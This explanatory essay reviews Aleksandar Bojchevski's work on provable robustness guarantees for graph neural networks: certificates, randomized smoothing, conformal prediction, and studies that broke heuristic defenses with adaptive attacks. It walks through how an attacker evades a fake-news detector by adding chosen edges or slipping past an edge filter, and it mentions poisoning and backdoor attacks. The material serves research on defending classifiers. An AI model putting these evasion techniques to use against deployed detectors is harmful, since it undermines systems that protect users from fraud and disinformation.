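# Aleksandar Bojchevski on why trustworthy machine learning needs provable guarantees

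## What does Bojchevski say guarantees are for?

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of whether people can rely on learned models in real use. Researchers in the field study what happens when data are noisy or someone tampers with them, how to tell when a model's answer is uncertain, and how to keep models from leaking private data or treating people unfairly. Aleksandar Bojchevski works on one approach to these problems, the *provable guarantee*, which is a mathematical statement about a model's behavior that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. According to his homepage, he wrote his doctorate on machine learning for graphs at the Technical University of Munich under Stephan Günnemann, stayed on as a postdoc, and then joined the faculty of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. He has been a professor of computer science at the University of Cologne since 2023.

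Bojchevski put his position most concisely in two talks. In *Machine Learning with Guarantees* (2023), he began by noting that high-stakes applications, from healthcare to the prediction of natural disasters, increasingly rely on learned models. He said most models are unreliable because people can manipulate them and they behave unpredictably on inputs that differ slightly from the training data. To make them trustworthy, he argued, "we need provable guarantees." He repeated the argument almost word for word in *From Risky to Reliable*, a talk at the University of Konstanz in April 2024.

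"Need" is a strong word there because it implies that testing is not enough, at least where the stakes are high. Many engineers would agree with Bojchevski that models are unreliable but would respond with more testing. The two abstracts state his claim without arguing for it. He argues for it in his papers, based on a record of defenses that passed their tests and then failed. A guarantee could still be necessary for trust without being sufficient.

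His group describes its aims more mildly. The Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, which he leads in Cologne, wants models that are "robust, uncertainty-aware, privacy-preserving, fair, and interpretable" as well as accurate, and studies guarantees "to increase trust". The University of Cologne's page about the lab lists both guarantees and graph-based models as research threads. According to the same page, the lab wants to handle the "long tail" of real data that may be noisy, adversarial, anomalous or different from the training data.

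Bojchevski cites several general uses of graph models as reasons to want guarantees. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) mentions fraud detection, breast cancer classification, protein interface prediction and the sorting of scientific papers. His dissertation, *Machine Learning on Graphs in the Presence of Noise and Adversaries* (2020), adds drug discovery and traffic forecasting. In the dissertation, he tests his certificates on standard research data, mainly citation networks and images.

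### A fake-news detector and its attackers

In *Graph Neural Networks*, a chapter on adversarial robustness, Günnemann mentions models that detect fake news on a social network, where the people posting it have a strong incentive to avoid detection. The network can be represented as a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Each story and each account is a node, and an edge joins an account to each story it shares. Users can add or delete these edges at any time.

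A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node from its own features and those of the nodes around it. Each layer transforms the features of every node and then combines them across neighbors, for example by averaging. With two layers, the label of a story depends on everything within two steps of it: the accounts that shared it and the other stories those accounts shared. GNNs work well because this extra information can distinguish a story even when its text looks innocent. Relying on it also makes them fragile, because someone can change the accounts and stories around a story, and possibly its label, without changing the story itself.

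A crude single-layer detector might assign every node a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flag a story when the average score of the story and its linked accounts is above 0.5. If the story scores 0.8 and the three accounts that shared it score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75 and the detector flags the story. The story's author can then remove the flag without changing the text by persuading three respectable accounts, with scores of 0.1 each, to share it too. This lowers the average to 3.3/7, or about 0.47.

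A deliberate change of this kind is an *adversarial perturbation*. Real GNNs are more complicated than an average, but they fail in much the same way. In his March 2021 talk at NEC Labs Europe, *Provably Robust Machine Learning on Graphs*, Bojchevski cited an experiment by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann in which attackers could get most nodes misclassified by perturbing a few edges. Günnemann reproduces a result of that work on a citation network and similarly concludes that an attacker could change the prediction for almost any node. Hostile users are much more common in a social network than in a citation network, and fake links are easy to create, so the result probably doesn't overstate the problem for the detector.

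Whether a model is robust depends on the *threat model*, the exact set of changes that the analyst assumes an attacker can make. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's threat model, the attacker can add or remove certain edges of a graph, called "fragile" edges, while the other edges are fixed. A global budget limits the number of changes across the whole graph, and a local budget limits the number at each node.

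Suppose the attacker can add or delete up to two of the story's links, and no account on the network scores below 0.1. The most damaging move is to add two accounts at 0.1, which lowers the average to 3.2/6, about 0.53, and the flag stays. Deleting links, or deleting one and adding one, leaves the average at 0.55 or higher. So no attack within this threat model can remove the flag. This small proof covers every pair of accounts on the network, including pairs that nobody thought to test.

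Suppose an engineer instead tests whether the detector survives three added links. She draws three accounts at random, all with middling scores of around 0.4, and gets an average of 0.6, so the flag holds. She could repeat this a thousand times with similar accounts and wrongly conclude that the detector is safe against three links. A proof would cover every perturbation the threat model allows, not only the ones she tried. Without a budget, 40 fragile edges already give more than a trillion possible graphs. A better tester would search for the most damaging accounts, but if she found none that removed the flag, she would know only that this particular search had failed.

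Nobody can work out the worst case for a real GNN by hand, because the layers are nonlinear and all the nodes interact. This requires a *robustness certificate*, which Bojchevski defined in the 2021 talk as a "provable guarantee that the prediction does not change". His example of a threat model was all graphs that differ from the original in up to five edges. The guarantee covers only changes within the threat model, so the proof for two links in the small example does not cover a third.

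The timing of an attack also matters. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model, as the author of the story did. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker alters the data before training. For example, a troll farm might run accounts that share accurate news for months so that the detector learns to treat them as respectable. Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural scenario when a GNN trains on the same graph whose nodes it has to label, which is a common setup in this research. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on evasion certificates, and Bojchevski listed poisoning among the open problems at the end of his 2021 talk.

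### Worst cases without an attacker

Bojchevski and Günnemann argued that worst-case analysis is useful even where there are no adversaries such as fraudsters or trolls, because it lets people reason about how a model behaves when things go as badly as they can. They called this "treating nature as an adversary". By this reasoning, a hospital should care about the worst case for a cancer classifier even though nobody rewires a protein network to fool it.

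Bojchevski develops this idea in his dissertation, where he explains that the graph a model receives is the product of a messy process. In a protein network, the edges come from experiments, text mining of scientific articles and genomic context, and whether an edge appears depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. In a social network, a "friendship" might mean that two people have exchanged at least ten messages. Lowering that threshold to nine changes the graph, even though no attacker is involved.

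A certificate also helps when nobody is attacking the model. Suppose the observed graph contains a few wrong edges, and the true graph lies within the budget. A certificate computed on the observed graph then shows that the model would have given the same answer on the unseen true graph. This is useful to a biologist with a noisy network.

One objection is that natural errors aren't chosen to fool the model. Günnemann himself notes that random perturbations often have a minor effect, while specially chosen ones can have a dramatic effect. In the fake-news example, three random accounts left the detector's flag in place, but three chosen accounts removed it. A worst-case guarantee can therefore be much stricter than ordinary noise requires, and a model may fail to earn a certificate even though everyday errors would rarely cause it to make a mistake.

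Natural changes in data can also exceed the budget of changes that a certificate covers. One example in Bojchevski's dissertation is data generated during a pandemic, which can differ significantly from normal data. A certificate for five edges does not cover a change on that scale. The argument from nature therefore works best when errors are few but their pattern is unknown, and when a wrong answer would do enough harm to justify the pessimism. Protein networks fit that description reasonably well. Disaster prediction, one of his two main examples, seems to fit less well, because shifting conditions are at least as much of a worry there as a few wrong inputs.

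### What he added after 2021

Bojchevski opened the 2021 talk with the question "Can you trust a horse?" He meant Clever Hans, a horse who amazed the German public in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators found that Hans was reading the body language of the people around him. Bojchevski drew the moral "Make sure your model is not a horse!" and spent the rest of the talk on certificates.

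The horse is a slightly odd symbol for certificates. A certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same under small changes, but that answer can still be wrong. Hans could have passed such a check as long as the changes didn't affect his questioner's body language. The 2021 talk lacked a guarantee about the true answer.

By 2023, Bojchevski was presenting two kinds of guarantee, first certificates and then conformal prediction, a procedure that replaces a single label with a set of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability. A fake-news detector might output only "fake" for a clear case and "fake or genuine" for an unclear one, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. One chapter of his dissertation had already tried to capture uncertainty by representing each node in a graph as a probability distribution, but without a guarantee.

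*From Risky to Reliable* covered conformal prediction first and certificates second. Bojchevski kept this new order in July 2026, when he spoke at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, so the change may reflect more than ease of teaching. In the abstract of *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2026), he noted that GNNs are now a building block of many systems and asked, "how can we trust them?" His slides for the talk begin with a model that labels a traffic sign "stop", first at 60% confidence and then at 99%. He said that for most models, the stated confidence does not match how often they are right.

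Bojchevski covered robustness in the second half. The aim in 2021 was to protect a single prediction, but in 2026 he used much of the same mathematics to keep prediction sets valid when an attacker perturbs the input. He still objected, as he had in 2019, that attackers easily break defenses that come without a proof.

Bojchevski has given less attention to guarantees for privacy and fairness. In the abstracts of his 2023 and 2024 talks he promised to close with an overview of them, but neither subject appears in the 2026 slides. He does not discuss the safety of large language models, AI regulation or catastrophic risk in the abstracts and slides of these talks or on his and his lab's web pages, and no interview in which he comments on language-model safety was found.

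In his most recent work, Bojchevski accepts a weaker kind of guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, published in November, still call certificates a "principled" answer to adversarial inputs, but object to how much computation they take. A certificate that works for any model can require about 2,000 runs of that model for every input, though nobody has tampered with most inputs. They propose a substitute check that takes far less computation, and prove that, averaged over many inputs, it approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped in at most, say, 5% of cases. In one test on photographs, the full certificate certified 70% of the images, using 1,950 runs per image. The substitute approved 56% with a single run per image, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

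This is still a provable guarantee, but it now applies to the average rather than the individual case. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit for rare classes. They recommend the method where people can tolerate a bounded number of errors, such as in dataset audits, robustness monitoring, high-volume content pipelines, and services that use the check that needs less computation to decide when to run the more demanding one. A fake-news filter would fit on that list, but diagnosis of a rare disease would not, and healthcare was the first example Bojchevski gave in 2023 of why guarantees are needed.

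## Why does he distrust defenses that have only been tested?

A *heuristic defense* is a method meant to make a model robust that has been tested but not proven to work. Bojchevski distrusts these defenses because most of the robustness tends to disappear once someone designs a better attack. In 2019, he and Günnemann wrote that such defenses are of limited use because a new attack can always break them, and called the contest a "cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders."

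A year later, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) wrote in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that "we should never assume" attackers will fail to break a defense in the future. This more careful claim is easier to support than the 2019 version because it requires only that nobody can rule out a defense being broken, not that every defense will be.

A slide in Bojchevski's July 2026 ICERM talk, headed "Bitter lesson: Defenses are easily broken", lists four studies that broke 10, 7, 13 and 7 defenses. The first three mostly concern image classifiers, and the fourth concerns GNNs.

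### The studies of image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did, with only about 10% more distortion to the images. Against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

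Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why many defenses look better than they are. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which indicates what slight change to the input would hurt the model most. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference that year, seven made the gradient useless or misleading. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and his coauthors got around this and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Bojchevski counts all seven as broken on his slide.

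Researchers tried the obvious remedy, which is to insist on adaptive tests. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the share of new defenses that their authors tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got around all 13 recent defenses they picked, without new techniques, although almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own authors. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one.

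Of the three studies, this one best supports Bojchevski's argument, because it shows that the better kind of test can also mislead. But Tramèr and colleagues were more cautious than he is on his slide. They chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, and they said explicitly that the underlying techniques might still have some merit.

### Seven defenses for graphs

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler et al., 2023), Bojchevski and his three co-authors asked whether graph researchers had made the same mistake. They first presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They surveyed 49 published defenses and found that almost nobody had tried an adaptive attack. Researchers usually computed an attack on an undefended network and then fed the altered graph to the defended one.

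The four sorted the 49 defenses by strategy and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type. They chose them before running any experiments and reported every result, so they couldn't leave out defenses that withstood the attacks. Some of the seven clean up the graph before the network uses it, for instance by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. Others change how the network trains or how it combines information from a node's neighbors.

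The experiments used two citation networks, Cora ML (2,485 nodes) and Citeseer (2,110 nodes). On each, the researchers ran evasion and poisoning attacks, aimed either at single nodes or at accuracy across the whole test set. The attacker could change up to 15% of all edges when attacking the test set, and up to twice a node's number of edges when attacking that node. To be fair to the defenses, the researchers first tried to retune each one to better resist adaptive attacks. They did the same for the undefended baseline network.

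They also needed a score that didn't depend on one arbitrary budget, so they plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a simple network that ignores edges, because below that level users would do better to ignore the graph.

By this measure, robustness was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under the usual ones. The 40% refers to the robustness score, not to percentage points of accuracy. Almost half the defenses did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others made little difference.

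The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified version to filter out suspicious edges. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attackers changed only 2% of the edges. Its developers were among the few who had tried an adaptive attack on their own defense, but their attack had done much less damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to build a first working attack on SVD-GCN, and half an hour for one of the other defenses.

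Two defenses, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some robustness in some settings, though less than originally reported. Bojchevski, Geisler and Günnemann lowered the estimate even for Soft-Median-GDC, which they had helped create.

### Why a known attack is a poor guide

For some of the seven defenses, the designers looked at the edges that one known attack tended to add, found a property that set those edges apart, and built a filter based on it.

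Suppose the designer of the fake-news detector notices that attackers recruit very respectable accounts to share very suspicious stories. She makes the detector ignore any link between a story and an account whose scores differ by more than 0.6. The story in the earlier example scores 0.8, so the three recruits at 0.1 no longer count and the flag stays. The defense looks perfect when tested against the old attack. But an attacker who knows about the filter can recruit accounts that score 0.2, which are just similar enough to pass. Four of them bring the average down to 3.8/8, or about 0.48, and the flag disappears. The attacker now needs four accounts instead of three, a far smaller improvement than the test suggested.

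*GPromptShield* (November 2026), which covers a newer family of graph models, gives the same diagnosis and concludes that defenders should stop relying on hand-picked properties. It suggests instead a detector that learns to recognize malicious edges from generated examples. This might be harder to evade, but the detector would still learn from particular attacks, as did the one that caught 98.5% of them in Carlini and Wagner's study.

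### What an attack can prove

A prediction's robustness can be defined as the largest number of edge changes it can survive, whichever edges the attacker picks. If a certificate proves that no two changes can flip the prediction, and the best known attack flips it with nine, its robustness is between two and eight. Finding an attack that needs only five changes narrows the range to between two and four. A failed attempt with three changes, like the engineer's random tests of the fake-news detector, does not narrow the range.

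Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a certificate as a lower bound on robustness and an attack as an upper bound. A model's accuracy under a tested attack is therefore the most it could keep under the worst possible attack, and people go wrong when they read it as a guaranteed minimum. Athalye and colleagues noted the same asymmetry between an attacker, who has to find only one successful attack, and a defender, who has to show that none exists.

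*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Bojchevski's own group, suggests that such a ceiling can be very loose. The best earlier attack on graphs, PRBCD, which he also helped develop, follows the gradient. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but an edge is either there or not, and two changes together can have the opposite effect from each one separately. EvA instead uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the most damaging sets of changes it has found and recombines them. On average it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

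The results for single nodes show the problem more directly. On Cora ML, PRBCD failed to flip 16 nodes even with ten changes each, while EvA failed on only two. So at least 14 nodes had seemed able to withstand ten changes but weren't. An engineer testing with PRBCD, then the best attack, couldn't have known this.

EvA also qualifies the 2022 results. Many of the networks it attacked, including some with defenses, became less accurate than a network that ignores edges when it changed about 5% of the edges around the target nodes. Soft-Median-GDC, one of the two survivors from 2022, stayed more accurate than that network until EvA changed at least 20%, so it has now withstood a stronger attack. EvA has to query the model a great many times, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede would be unrealistic for some attackers. They also used it to reduce the number of predictions that a certificate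 covers and to undermine conformal prediction sets.

### From broken defenses to guarantees

Many defenses broke, but that alone is far from showing that we need provable guarantees, partly because some held up. In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the manipulated examples correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested a version of this on small photographs, and the model still classified 47% of them correctly under attack. They concluded that the original claims about the defense held. This defense was one of two, out of nine, that did not depend on a misleading gradient, and Bojchevski's slide leaves it out.

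Mujkanovic and colleagues also left adversarial training out of their study. It requires a clean graph to train on, which a poisoning attack takes away, and designing an adaptive poisoning attack against it would have taken an enormous amount of computation. They also thought that adversarial training against changed edges was an unsolved problem that needed its own paper. These are fair reasons, but they mean the 40% figure doesn't cover the most successful heuristic defense for images. EvA fills part of this gap, since it reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained GNNs too. Training a network on EvA's own attacks brought only a small improvement.

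The 2022 datasets were also small, and Mujkanovic and colleagues explained that most of the defenses could barely run on anything larger. Results differed even between the two networks, with GRAND doing well on Citeseer and less well on Cora ML. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found that EvA was stronger than PRBCD on two graphs of Amazon products and on a citation network of about 170,000 papers. This makes it less likely that the weakness of earlier tests was specific to two small graphs, though it doesn't show how the seven defenses would perform on those other graphs.

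A more serious objection is that adaptive attackers know the model, its parameters, the data and the defense, while real attackers rarely know all of this, as Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledged. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with attackers who can see the training data but not the model. They included GNNGuard, one of the seven defenses from 2022, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. When a standard attack changed a single edge per target on Cora, an undefended network misclassified 29.6% of the targets, compared with 6.8% for a network using GNNGuard. So a defense that fails against a fully informed attacker can still be useful against a less informed one.

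Ngo and colleagues also think that attack studies can make GNNs look more fragile than they are, because researchers tend to pick targets with few edges. Well-connected nodes are much harder to flip, even without a defense. But their benchmark shows that good test results can mislead too. On one dataset, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, GNNGuard avoided misclassifying any targets by deleting every edge in the graph.

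Bojchevski treats testing as necessary but insufficient. In 2022, he and his coauthors recommended adaptive attacks as the "gold standard" for evaluating defenses, and argued that whoever proposes a defense must prove that it works. They released a collection of altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. Failing on any of them shows that a defense isn't robust in the worst case, but they stressed that passing doesn't show that it is.

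Some researchers now work this way. *RGDM* (November 2026) proposes a defense based on generating synthetic graph structure, tests it against adaptive attacks, and reports statistically significant gains under them on every dataset. It then adds a caveat that few graph defense papers would have included in 2021: the results support robustness to the tested attacks, "not certification against arbitrary white box attacks," in which the attacker has full access to the model.

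Sebastian Szyller, a professor at Aalto University who works on trustworthy machine learning, thinks that no amount of careful testing is enough. In his talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* (2026), he made the same point about bounds and added that relying on failed attacks "assumes you're the best attacker," when "tomorrow's attacker is already better." His model of a strong guarantee is cryptography, where breaking a scheme would mean solving a problem that nobody has managed to solve. But the comparison partly weakens his argument, because people believe those problems are hard largely because capable mathematicians have tried to solve them for a long time and failed. A long enough record of failed attacks can justify some confidence, even if it never amounts to a proof. Few graph defenses have such a record, though adversarial training for images has come closer.

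The history of broken defenses therefore supports a narrower claim than Bojchevski's, which is that a published robustness score is not a safe minimum. Guaranteeing a minimum would require a proof even if no earlier defense had failed, because testing against attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness. The earlier failures show that the true minimum can be far below the published score.

Whether a proof is more useful than a well-tested defense also depends on how much the proof covers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews defenses for image models, recounts the same series of broken defenses but describes adversarial training as still robust in tests. However, adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Certificates come with a proof, but the changes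 they cover are typically smaller than those an attacker could make to an image unnoticed.

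## What does a robustness certificate prove, and where does it stop?

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues warned that attackers may break any heuristic defense and added that certificates are "by definition unbreakable." A successful attack within the threat model would contradict the certificate's proof, so no attacker can find one, however clever. For this reason, Bojchevski and Günnemann saw no need to test their 2019 certificate against known attacks.

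A robustness certificate does not cover attacks outside its threat model, and the label it certifies may be wrong even without an attack. For many predictions, no one can find a proof. A method's usefulness therefore depends largely on which models it can handle and how often it finds a proof, and Bojchevski's two main methods differ a lot in both respects.

### Exact answers for one family of models

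Bojchevski and Günnemann chose models whose predictions have a simple form. A neural network scores each node from its own features. A node's final score is a weighted average of these scores across the graph, with weights given by personalized PageRank. In the fake-news network, for example, a random walker starts at a story, follows edges at random and sometimes jumps back to the story. An account's weight in the story's average is the share of time the walker spends at that account.

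An attacker who changes edges changes only the weights. The lead of "fake" over "genuine" is also a weighted average, so the task is to find the smallest lead that any allowed graph can produce. If that lead is positive, no allowed change flips the label.

When the attacker is limited only by a budget per node, an algorithm can find the smallest lead without trying every graph. It starts with some set of changes, computes their effect, picks the most damaging changes at each node, and repeats until the lead stops shrinking. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that this procedure ends at the worst possible graph. The procedure took a few seconds with 10,000 fragile edges. If the smallest lead is negative, the algorithm has found an actual attack, so it can prove whether or not each node is robust.

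A global budget makes the problem much harder, because each change made at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve large cases exactly. They solved an easier version in which an edge can be partly present. This gives the attacker more options than a real attacker has, so a positive lead still proves that the prediction is robust. A negative lead doesn't settle whether it is, because the attack may rely on partial edges, which a real graph can't have.

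They also trained models to keep the smallest lead large. This increased the share of certifiably robust nodes by up to about 13%, and on Citeseer the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, so making a model more robust doesn't have to lower its accuracy. The main drawback, which Bojchevski listed in his 2021 talk, is "limited applicability", because most GNNs don't have this simple form.

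### A majority vote for any model

*Randomized smoothing* doesn't require access to the model's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common label as the prediction. Two similar inputs produce many of the same copies, which limits how much a small change to the input can shift the share of copies given each label.

Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies to find the winning label, then up to a million to estimate its share of the vote. Because an estimate from a sample can be wrong, they replaced it with a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence. They then calculated how far the share could fall if the attacker chose the worst allowed input and the model were the least robust one consistent with that bound. If the share stays above one half, the winning label cannot change. This worst-case assumption about the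 model is pessimistic, but it means the proof needs only the real model's votes.

The calculation is simplest for images, where the usual noise is Gaussian: each value in the image changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, a paper that Bojchevski co-wrote, give the bound that Jeremy Cohen and his coauthors derived for this case. If the winning label has a share of at least p, then after an attack that moves the input a distance d, its share is at least

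Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816, so at a distance of 0.3 the share is still at least Φ(0.68), or about 0.75. It can fall to one half only when d reaches the certified radius, which is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64.

A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 0.64 or every value by about 0.012, which is roughly three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

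The radius also depends on the number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, the lower bound at 99% confidence is only 0.955, for a radius of 0.85. With 10,000 unanimous copies, it is 0.9995, for a radius of about 1.66. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* lists the need for so many samples as a limitation. *RRISE* (2026) proposes estimating the radius with a surrogate, which saves time when many inputs share the same model and noise. An estimated radius is a guarantee only if someone proves that it doesn't exceed the true one.

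Smoothing has this drawback, but Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it has so far scaled to larger models and datasets than exact methods have, with better certified accuracy.

### Why graphs need a different kind of noise

An edge is either there or not, so noise on a graph has to add and delete edges. The simplest scheme, flipping every possible edge with the same probability, adds too many because real graphs have very few of their possible edges. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and almost eight million possible edges. Flipping just 1% of them adds about 79,000 random edges, or some 28 per node, when the average node has about six, so the model would be voting mostly on noise.

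Bojchevski and colleagues instead used *sparsity-aware* noise, with separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges. In one experiment they deleted 40% of the existing edges but added each missing edge with a probability of 2 in 100,000, which adds about 160 edges in all by the same count. According to their slides on the paper, sparsity-aware noise raised the average number of deletions they could certify from 1.75 to 6.47.

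The proof is easiest to follow when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge of the fake-news network with probability 0.8, and at least 95% of the resulting copies are labeled "fake". An attacker then deletes ten edges from the network. The noise had already deleted those ten edges in 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%, of the original copies, and these follow the same distribution as copies of the attacked graph. At most 5% of the original copies were labeled "genuine". Even if all of them fell within that 10.7%, they would make up less than half of it, so "fake" still wins after the attack. With eleven deleted edges, the share shrinks to 8.6%, and the proof fails because 5% is more than half of that.

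Bojchevski and colleagues also made the calculation much faster by noticing that only the edges the attacker changes affect the result. If the attacker changes five edges, their method sorts the possible noisy copies into just six groups, however large the graph is. An earlier method by Guang-He Lee and coauthors could need on the order of n⁴ groups for a graph with n nodes.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds with the same result. Neither figure includes running the model on the noisy copies. With that included, certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

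The ImageNet results from 2020 were modest. The model provably classified 53.8% of photographs correctly when an attacker could change one value in the image, 33.8% for three values, 24.4% for five and 17.6% for seven. An ImageNet photograph typically has more than 100,000 values, though the attacker could set those it changed to anything. On graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was "really robust", especially to changed edges. Added edges were the hardest to certify.

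### Less pessimistic proofs

Smoothing ignores the structure of the model, which the authors called both the method's main advantage and one of its biggest disadvantages. In particular, it ignores that all predictions on a graph share the same input. In his 2021 talk, Bojchevski said the certificates are so pessimistic because they treat each node independently, as if the attacker could use a different graph against each one.

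Suppose three stories are in separate parts of the network, each certified against five deleted edges, and the attacker can delete ten. No single story is certified against ten deletions, but changing the predictions for two would take at least twelve, so at most one can change. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into an optimization problem for whole graphs in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, first presented at the ICLR conference in 2021. On Citeseer, the average number of deleted node attributes they could certify rose from 7.18 to 351.73.

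The larger number measures how many predictions hold at once, without identifying which ones. This is useful to a platform that wants to limit its overall error rate, but less useful to a patient who cares about one diagnosis.

The improvement also depends on each prediction using only a small part of the graph. An attacker who can add edges can connect any node to any other, so the improvement disappears. Schuchardt and colleagues considered this a minor problem because edge additions are "less relevant in practice". That is hard to reconcile with the argument in the 2020 paper that in many applications attackers can add edges more easily than remove them. In the fake-news example, recruiting accounts to share a story is easier than removing other people's shares.

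The 2020 paper gives a partial answer. If attackers have already added ten edges, a certificate for ten deletions also covers the original graph. It doesn't cover edges they might add later.

Scholten and colleagues' hierarchical smoothing addresses attackers who control a few nodes but can change those nodes a lot. Earlier methods either added noise to every node or hid entire nodes from the model. Hierarchical smoothing adds noise only to a randomly chosen subset of nodes. On both Cora-ML and small photographs, this gave better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness than either earlier approach. For graphs, Scholten and colleagues implemented it only for changes to node attributes.

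The method can certify robustness only up to a limited number of attacked nodes. If each node gets noise with probability 0.81, one of the settings that worked well on Cora-ML, the noise covers three attacked nodes at once in about 53% of copies, but four in only 43%, less than half. The proof can use only those copies, so it can never certify robustness to an attack on four nodes at this setting, however robust the model is. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

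### How much of a real attack the threat model covers

In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) objected that almost all graph certificates cover only attacks that make one type of change. A fake user on a social network can edit a profile, change connections and create new accounts in the same attack.

The criticism is a little unfair to the 2020 paper. Bojchevski and colleagues had already computed a joint certificate for node classification on Cora-ML, covering simultaneous changes to edges and attributes, with results only slightly worse than for one type of change. Li and Wang list the method as merely adaptable to such changes. But the certificate did not cover an attacker who also creates new accounts.

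AGNNCert covers all of these changes and replaces random noise with a fixed division of the graph. In its simpler version, a formula assigns each edge to one of many subgraphs, the model classifies the node in each subgraph, and the majority vote decides the label. Changing one edge alters only one subgraph, and so changes at most one vote. If 80 of 100 votes are "fake" and 20 are "genuine", changing 29 edges leaves "fake" ahead by at least 51 to 49. A second version puts all of an account's outgoing edges in the same subgraph, so a new fake account affects only one vote, however many edges it creates.

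This proof is certain, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of error. At 99% confidence per node, an engineer who certifies 1,000 nodes should allow for up to ten false certificates on average. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for nodes against 200 changes, and ran the method on a graph with two million nodes.

Two hundred changes may be enough to change the correct label. The average node in Cora-ML has about six edges, so 200 changes could replace its whole neighborhood many times over. If three respected news agencies share a suspicious story, that may be real evidence that the story is true, and a detector should not be guaranteed to ignore it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Position* that the nearest input with a different label may lie across a true boundary between classes. A larger radius is therefore better only if the changes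 inside it don't alter the correct label.

Attackers can also make changes that the certificate doesn't cover. The Gaussian radius of 0.64 covers changing every value in a photograph by 0.01 but not by 0.02, though people might not notice either change. Cullen and colleagues add that such threat models usually exclude rotating or shifting an image.

Certificates against poisoning are less developed. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), existing ones rely on simple schemes, such as training on random subsets of the data or randomly flipping labels. The paper proposes a more general framework for smoothing against poisoning and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training.

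### Stable predictions and secure systems

Even within the threat model, a smoothing certificate applies only to the majority vote. The original model may label an input differently from the vote, as Bojchevski and colleagues illustrate in their slides. An engineer who certifies the vote but deploys the original model to save time has no guarantee.

The vote can be stable and wrong. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a vote share of 0.75. Its predictions would all be certified, but it would be useless. Bojchevski and Günnemann knew of this problem in 2019. Besides certifying predicted labels, they measured *certifiable accuracy*, the share of nodes whose predictions are both robust and correct. It was fairly close to ordinary accuracy for small budgets and fell gradually as the budget grew. But computing it requires the true labels, which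 nobody has for new inputs.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a manipulated input can have its own certificate, so a certificate does not show that an input is clean. However, the manipulation can have changed the label only if the attacker went beyond the certified radius.

The authors fear that people will take "guaranteed" to mean safe and neglect other protections, so that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security". They also argue that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows them where not to look for a successful attack. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

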